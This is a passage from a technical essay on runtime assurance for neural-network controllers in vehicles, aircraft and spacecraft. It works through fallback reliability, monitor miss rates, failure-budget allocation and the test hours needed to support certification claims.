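A *fail-safe* fallback brings the plant to a state where it can stay, such as a rover at a standstill or a reactor that has shut down. A *fail-operational* fallback has to keep the plant working. An airliner in cruise can't stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying until someone lands it or the main controller can safely resume control.

The time this takes has a large effect on f. Suppose the fallback's hardware fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour while it is in control:

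| Task | Time in control | Chance of a hardware failure |
|---|---|---|
| Brake a car to a standstill | 10 seconds | 3×10⁻⁸ |
| Drive a car to the hard shoulder | 1 minute | 2×10⁻⁷ |
| Fly an airliner to a suitable airport | 2 hours | 2×10⁻⁵ |

The airliner's figure is almost seven times the allocation's allowance for f, so the airliner would need a redundant fallback. Its fallback also has to handle everything that can happen in two hours, including bad weather, other traffic and the landing. Each of these makes the fallback more complex and harder to verify, even though simplicity was the main reason to trust it.

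Littlewood and Rushby describe a monitor of this kind as turning a malfunction into a loss of function, which some larger system then has to make up for. They consider a pair of shutdown channels, like those in a reactor, best suited to plants with a safe state. They see monitored architectures as an attempt to extend the benefits of such a pair to plants that have to keep running.

A car's fallback can brake in its lane or drive to the hard shoulder, and both carry risks. Braking in the lane takes ten seconds and requires little beyond working brakes, but it leaves the car where others may hit it. Driving to the hard shoulder avoids that, but the fallback then has to steer, find a gap and recognise the edge of the road, possibly using the same sensors whose data the neural controller had just misread.

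A car that stops without hitting anything can still block traffic. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. No monitor had stopped these cars, but a design fault in a monitor could have a similar effect. Cars with the same software share the same fault, so a situation that triggers a false alarm in one may stop dozens on the same street.

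### Evidence for a fallback that rarely runs

Littlewood and Rushby's bounds stop at the alarm. They leave the recovery mechanism to future work, so engineers need separate evidence for f.

A proof that the fallback keeps the plant safe may not cover how long recovery takes. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) argues that existing design methods set no real-time deadline for recovery and don't try to make the safe operating region as large as possible, so they guarantee safety only eventually and only over a small region. It proposes a method that includes both requirements.

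Service experience can support a proof, but it accumulates slowly. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 3×10⁻⁶, engineers need about a million takeovers without a fallback failure. At one takeover every 91 hours, that takes 91 million hours of operation, or just over a year for 10,000 vehicles running day and night. False alarms help because each one exercises the fallback, but only about 91,000 of the million takeovers would follow real controller failures. From those alone, engineers could show only that f is below about 3×10⁻⁵. If the fallback failed that often after real controller failures, it would use up another 3×10⁻⁸ of the budget.

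Engineers can get more relevant evidence by recording the plant's state whenever the neural controller gets into trouble, in operation or in a simulator, and then running the fallback from each of those states with different winds, loads and road surfaces. This would catch a fallback that is too weak, like the one in Al-Eryani's simulated phone network. The results still depend on how accurately the simulator models the plant.

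A fallback can also be broken long before anyone needs it. If its hardware fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a technician tests it every 100 hours, it will be out of order for 5×10⁻⁵ of the time on average. That is 17 times the allocation's f. A test every two hours would reduce this to 10⁻⁶, but only if the test finds every fault. Suppose it misses one fault in ten, and those stay hidden until a full inspection every 10,000 hours. They alone keep the fallback out of order for

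0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 10,000 ÷ 2 = 5×10⁻⁴

of the time, so testing more often would barely help. A more thorough test would.

The fallback determines how thoroughly engineers can test it. If its software runs continuously in the background, they can compare its commands with expected ones, which reveals a crashed program but not a stuck valve. Giving the fallback control in easy conditions tests the whole chain, including the switch. Everyday driving tests a car's brakes, though gentle braking won't reveal that their maximum force has dropped. A full test of a drone's parachute uses it up, so engineers have to test samples from the same batch and assume the rest are alike.

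The timing of a test also matters. On Flight 903, the displays were blank because their computers were busy testing themselves.

### Letting the controller recover by itself

Engineers can reduce the demands on the fallback by using it less. They can enlarge the recoverable set, as Jäger and colleagues do, or change what they certify. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies only the recovery mode and never filters the main controller's commands at the boundary of a safe set. Its guarantee holds as long as a certified switch to the recovery mode remains possible. Engineers then need an accurate model only of the recovery mode, but any error in that model undermines the whole guarantee.

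If a controller adapts to faults, a monitor may also interrupt a recovery that was about to succeed. When a thruster starts pushing the wrong way, for example, the spacecraft will behave badly until the controller has identified the fault, and that behaviour can trigger the monitor. If the switch is latched, the controller never regains control.

In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) simulated a spacecraft with a learned controller that estimates actuator faults in flight and corrects for them. The controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. A conventional controller that took no account of faults recovered from none. Shojaei found that a protective layer, or shield, that latched into a safe hold could suppress even the learned controller.

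The remedy is to set a recovery deadline using conformal prediction, which Sinha and colleagues used to calibrate their monitor. Engineers record how long successful recoveries take. With 999 recordings, they can set the deadline at the 950th shortest time. If future faults resemble the recorded ones, a controller that will eventually recover has at most a 5% chance of missing the deadline.

Shojaei's controller recovered from 94.4% of faults, which would be 944 recoveries in 1,000 faults of the same kind. A shield that latched immediately would interrupt all 944. With this deadline, it would interrupt about 47 of them (5%) on average and still catch the 56 failures to recover. The 5% is only an example. Shojaei reports that the actual system kept the controller "94.5% autonomous" while still catching failures to recover.

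The deadline limits how often the shield interrupts a successful recovery, but it also delays the fallback and doesn't by itself guarantee that the fallback can still save the plant when the time is up. A spacecraft far from other objects may be able to wait for minutes, while the F-16 over Arizona could not have waited long. Engineers therefore have to show separately that the plant stays in the recoverable set until the deadline, or let the shield intervene earlier if the plant is about to leave that set.

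The deadline also depends on which faults engineers recorded. For faults outside the training range, even a retrained controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time. Training on four times as much data from within that range made the controller worse. Shojaei concludes that the variety of faults in training matters more than the amount of data.

### Checking the whole journey

A monitor can also intervene less often by predicting further ahead. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, consider commands that are safe for the next few seconds but would make the car fail its mission. A planner might skip a required checkpoint, head into a restricted area or use so much fuel that the car can't reach its destination. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete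 its mission. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

They deliberately introduced faults into the planner's commands and ran each method 108 times in a driving simulator:

| Method | Missions completed | Takeovers per run |
|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 1.4 |
| Monitor that checks the current state of the mission | 44% | 30.3 |
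| Monitor that predicts the rest of the mission | 73% | 5.4 |

The predictive monitor intervened far less often than the one that checked only the current state, but about four times as often as Simplex. It intervenes to protect the mission as well as the car. In a smaller trial, with 36 runs per method and a neural network issuing the commands, the predictive monitor raised the completion rate from 28% to 75%.

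With a one-step prediction, the fallback took control 16.8 times per run and the car completed 52% of its missions. Predicting four steps ahead reduced takeovers to 5.2 per run and raised the completion rate to 72%. Predicting six or eight steps ahead brought almost no further improvement.

Tsai and Hariri also ran the monitor without planner faults to count false alarms. It wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on the setting, and 8% with the four-step prediction they recommend. These figures are rough because there were probably only about six runs for each setting, since the average number of takeovers is always a multiple of one-sixth.

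The remaining failures are more worrying for a failure budget. In all 30 runs in which the predictive monitor did not save the mission, the fallback had taken over but could not recover. Detection was late or absent in nine of these runs, and traffic was dense in 21. In 24, the car also failed to stay within safe driving limits. Even if only one takeover failed in each of those 24 runs, the fallback failed in about 4% of the experiment's roughly 590 takeovers, which is more than 10,000 times the allocation's f. The 4% is not an estimate for a real car, because the experiment used deliberate faults and a simple fallback. Tsai and Hariri conclude that their system needs stronger recovery control and the ability to replan the mission.

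## How modest can the controller's certified probability be?

In the worked allocation, the neural controller may cause the hazard about once in 825 hours, so its certified probability of getting through an hour safely can be as low as 99.88%, although the whole system may cause the hazard only once in ten million hours. This assumes that the monitor misses no more than 3 in 100,000 of this particular controller's failures. Demonstrating that miss rate on the road would take more hours than testing the complete vehicle against its target.

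### Solving the budget for λ

The budget adds up missed failures, fallback failures and common causes. If we treat 1 − m as 1, which errs very slightly on the safe side, we can solve it for the controller's failure rate:

λ ≤ (T − s − φf) / (m + f)

The numerator is the part of the target that remains after common causes and after fallback failures that follow false alarms. The denominator is the chance that a controller failure leads to the hazard, because either the monitor misses it or the fallback can't handle it. The worked allocation gives

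(10⁻⁷ − 3×10⁻⁸ − 3×10⁻⁸) / (3×10⁻⁵ + 3×10⁻⁶) = 1.2×10⁻³ per hour

Improving the monitor can raise this limit to at most 1.3×10⁻² failures per hour, or one in 75 hours, at m = 0, because the fallback still fails sometimes. The XV-15 controller's proven bound of 0.05 failures per hour exceeds even that limit. Also removing every false alarm and common-cause failure would raise the limit only to 0.033 per hour, so engineers would need a better fallback as well.

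### How the limit depends on independence

The table varies what engineers can show about the monitor and the controller, and keeps the other figures from the allocation. The last column gives how many failure-free hours support the limit with 95% confidence.

| What engineers can show | Changed figure | Highest λ per hour | Test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's miss rate holds for this controller's failures | none | 1.2×10⁻³ | 2,500 |
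| It misses these failures 10 times more often | m = 3×10⁻⁴ | 1.3×10⁻⁴ | 23,000 |
| It misses them 100 times more often | m = 3×10⁻³ | 1.3×10⁻⁵ | 225,000 |
| It misses all of them, as with a shared obstacle list | m = 1 | 4×10⁻⁸ | 75 million |
| Common causes are more frequent than planned | s = 7×10⁻⁸ | no controller is good enough | no test helps |
| The monitor's bound holds for every controller | λ drops out | no limit for safety | none for safety |

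A factor of 100 isn't extreme. The earlier example in which the same 1% of demands were hard for both channels produced exactly that.

Without a monitor there would be no false alarms, and the controller's failure probability would have to stay below 7×10⁻⁸ per hour to leave room for common-cause failures. The monitor in the first row relaxes that limit by a factor of about 17,000. If it misses 100 times more often than planned, it still relaxes the limit by a factor of about 190, so partial independence is worth having. A monitor that misses everything is worse than none, because its false alarms use up part of the budget.

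In the fifth row, common causes and fallback failures after false alarms already add up to the whole target, so improving or testing the controller can't help.

The last row needs a monitor like the one Wan and colleagues describe, with a bound that no controller can exceed, and that bound must meet the target by itself. The controller's failure rate then affects only availability, meaning how often the fallback interrupts the trip. An operator who accepts one interruption in 100 hours needs about 300 hours of testing to support that rate.

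### Test hours for the controller

If failures arrive at a constant rate, engineers who see none in about 3/λ hours can be 95% confident that the rate is below λ. A hundred vehicles running day and night can collect 2,500 hours in about a day and 225,000 in three months. A controller that had to meet 10⁻⁹ per hour by itself would need 3×10⁹ hours without a failure.

Even 95% confidence is weaker than it may sound. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that after a test without failures, an observer with no other knowledge should expect only a one-in-two chance of going the same length of time again without a failure.

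When the target is very strict, fixing faults as they appear still requires very long tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extrapolated the debugging records of six programs to a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. At a target of 1.2×10⁻³ per hour, the failures that matter show up within hundreds of hours, so a cycle of testing and retraining is practical. But a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nothing limits how much harm it does. Engineers therefore have to restart the count of test hours after every retraining, which is manageable when the test takes 2,500 hours but much harder when it takes 225,000.

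A controller can also meet the limit and still be likely to fail the test. The controller in the worked allocation fails once in 1,000 hours, which is within the limit, but it has only an 8% chance of completing 2,500 hours without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 4×10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly 30 times lower than the limit. Engineers can instead run a longer test and accept some failures, but for a controller this close to the limit, they would need about 75,000 hours, with about 75 failures, to reach 95% confidence.

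The budget has five inputs, and a 5% doubt about each could add up to a 25% doubt about the result. To keep the total at 5%, engineers could allow 1% for each input. The controller would then need to run for 4.6/λ hours, or 3,800 hours, without a failure.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Under the allocation, we would expect about 25 false alarms in 2,500 hours with the monitor switched on. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that engineers have to reconstruct from the logs what would have happened without the intervention. The answer depends on a model of the car and of how other drivers would have reacted.

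### Test hours for the monitor

To show with 95% confidence that m is below 3×10⁻⁵, engineers must observe 100,000 real controller failures without a miss. Collecting that many at one failure per 1,000 hours takes 10⁸ hours. Testing the complete vehicle against the target of 10⁻⁷ takes only 3×10⁷ hours.

This result holds for other numbers too. Collecting 3/m failures at a rate of λ takes 3/(λm) hours, and λm is the share of the target that engineers have given to missed failures. That share is smaller than the whole target, so supporting it takes longer than supporting the target directly. A worse controller fails more often, but it also needs a better monitor, and the two effects cancel. Estimating the controller's rate and the monitor's coverage separately, the approach that Terrosi and colleagues criticise, therefore saves testing only if engineers get the controller failures from somewhere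 other than ordinary driving.

A shorter test can easily fail to expose a bad monitor. In 100,000 hours, the controller would fail about 100 times. A monitor 100 times worse than planned would miss 0.3 of those failures on average, so the test would have a 74% chance of showing no misses. Butler and Finelli give a starker example with two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

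Coarse records make the problem worse. In a hypothetical log from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If only 40 of those decisions called for an intervention, the miss rate m is 5%, but dividing the misses by all 50,000 decisions gives 4×10⁻⁵.

The type of error also matters. In Salako and Muhammad's analysis, if the log records only that the monitor made one error, a cautious assessor can regain confidence after enough further correct decisions. If the log records that the error was a missed danger, the same assessor may never regain confidence, because a monitor good enough to approve might almost never miss a danger. The less detailed log therefore supports the more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor is trying to be cautious in both cases.

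### What simulation and proof assume

Since road testing can't supply enough controller failures, the evidence for m has to come mainly from simulation or proof.

Simulation is better suited to testing a monitor than a controller. Butler and Finelli show that test time depends on how often a system receives an input and how quickly engineers can test one. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, with each test taking a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs about 1.1 million years of testing, but one with a single input a day needs only 1.3 years. A neural controller receives inputs frequently, while the monitor has to catch a real failure only about once in 1,000 hours. If simulating one such failure takes a minute, one computer can simulate 100,000 in 69 days.

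Those 100,000 cases have to resemble the failures the controller produces, in the right proportions. Letting them arise naturally would take 10⁸ simulated hours, or about 14 months on 1,000 computers each running ten times faster than real time. Starting from recorded or deliberately provoked failures is much quicker, but then engineers have to justify their mix of failures.

Revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They now doubted the software that runs the tests and the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each result was correct. For example, if the oracle and the monitor are both designed on the assumption that the car can brake at 6 m/s², the oracle will approve interventions that come too late on a damp road, and running more tests will only repeat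 the mistake.

A proof can cover every case, including failures that nobody has recorded, but only if its model matches reality. In most engineering, a margin such as a thicker beam can make up for a mismatch. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that software often has no clear quantity to add a margin to. A monitor for a physical plant usually has one, such as the braking figure used to calculate its recoverable set.

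Experience with earlier monitors adds little confidence in a new one unless there have been a great many. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and we know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Supporting a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³ would therefore take 998 earlier successes. Formal methods ought to do better, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

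### Combining a certificate with test hours

A certificate for the neural controller covers only a model, and test hours cover only the conditions tested. Together they can support a stronger claim than either alone.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to combine earlier evidence with test results without being too optimistic. The assessor states a confidence θ that the true failure rate is at most some low value ε. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement.

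Their example is a self-driving car that should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the US. Showing this with 95% confidence from road testing alone requires 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident of that, the method requires 476 million.

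For the neural controller, ε can be the rate in the certificate, and θ the confidence that the certificate holds for the real machine. If λ* is the limit from the budget, the theorem gives the hours without a failure needed for 95% confidence:

t = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (λ* − ε)

For λ* = 1.2×10⁻³ per hour:

| Certified rate ε | Confidence θ in the certificate | Test hours |
|---|---|---|
| no certificate | – | 2,500 |
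| 1.2×10⁻⁴ per hour | 90% | 690 |
| 1.2×10⁻⁴ per hour | 50% | 2,700 |
| 1.2×10⁻⁴ per hour | 10% | 4,700 |
| 6×10⁻⁴ per hour | 90% | 1,200 |
| 1.2×10⁻³ per hour | 90% | no amount is enough |

The last row matters when the certified figure is exactly the modest one the budget allows. If the certificate is wrong, the true rate may be only just above the limit, and in the worst case a test can't distinguish the two. A certificate therefore needs some margin below the limit to benefit from testing. It also has to be credible, since at 50% confidence it saves no test hours.

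Engineers can also handle a doubtful assumption by counting every violation of it as a failure, as Littlewood and Strigini describe. Suppose the certificate guarantees at most 10⁻⁴ failures per hour as long as the wind stays below some speed, and stronger wind occurs in one hour in 1,000. The controller's failure rate is then at most 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ = 1.1×10⁻³ per hour, which is just within its allowed rate. Engineers can measure wind without waiting for an accident. However, if the monitor's recoverable set relies on the same wind limit, the strong-wind hours belong in the common-cause rate s, where even one hazard in 10,000 such hours would use up the whole target.

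Engineers may combine the certificate with test results only if both cover the same version of the controller and the same hazard, and the test conditions match those of real operation. The test also needs new runs, because those used to fit the plant model have already influenced the certificate and would be counted twice.

Evidence from other conditions or earlier versions is much weaker. In one example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions replace only about 120 in the new ones. Zhao and colleagues consider an updated car whose old version drove 69 million miles without a death. The new version still needs about 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% confident that the update is no less safe, and 170 million if the assessor is only 80% confident.

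### Relief, or a harder claim about the monitor?

Runtime assurance arguably offers real relief because it makes the requirement on the controller, the part engineers understand least, thousands of times easier to meet. Hobbs and colleagues see it as a near-term route to certification for controllers that don't fit traditional safety standards. It also lets engineers try new controllers on real hardware without giving up safety. At 2,500 hours, the controller's test is short enough for a company to repeat after each retraining. The monitor must meet a stricter requirement, but it is a much smaller component with a simpler task.

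Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper partly supports this view. One way it proposes to avoid the testing problem is to design the surrounding system so that no complex software needs extremely high reliability, which leads to separate safety mechanisms.

The opposing view is that this only moves the difficulty to showing that m = 3×10⁻⁵, without which the modest controller figure is worthless. Nobody can show this by ordinary driving, so it would take a proof or a simulation, and either may leave out the situation that matters. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, starts from the observation that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents "are so often wrong".

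A monitor allows the controller's certified probability to be more modest when a simple measurement reveals the danger, as with Cofer's taxiing aircraft. The same is doubtful for a monitor that has to recognise obstacles.

Engineers can also accept a less reliable monitor if they require a more reliable controller. With m = 10⁻⁴, one of the usual British claim limits, the controller's limit is 3.9×10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which requires about 7,700 failure-free hours of testing. With m = 10⁻³, the limit is 4×10⁻⁵ per hour, which requires 75,000 hours, or about a month with 100 vehicles. That is a long test to repeat after every update, but supporting m = 10⁻³ would take only 3,000 controller failures without a miss, compared with 100,000 for the original figure.
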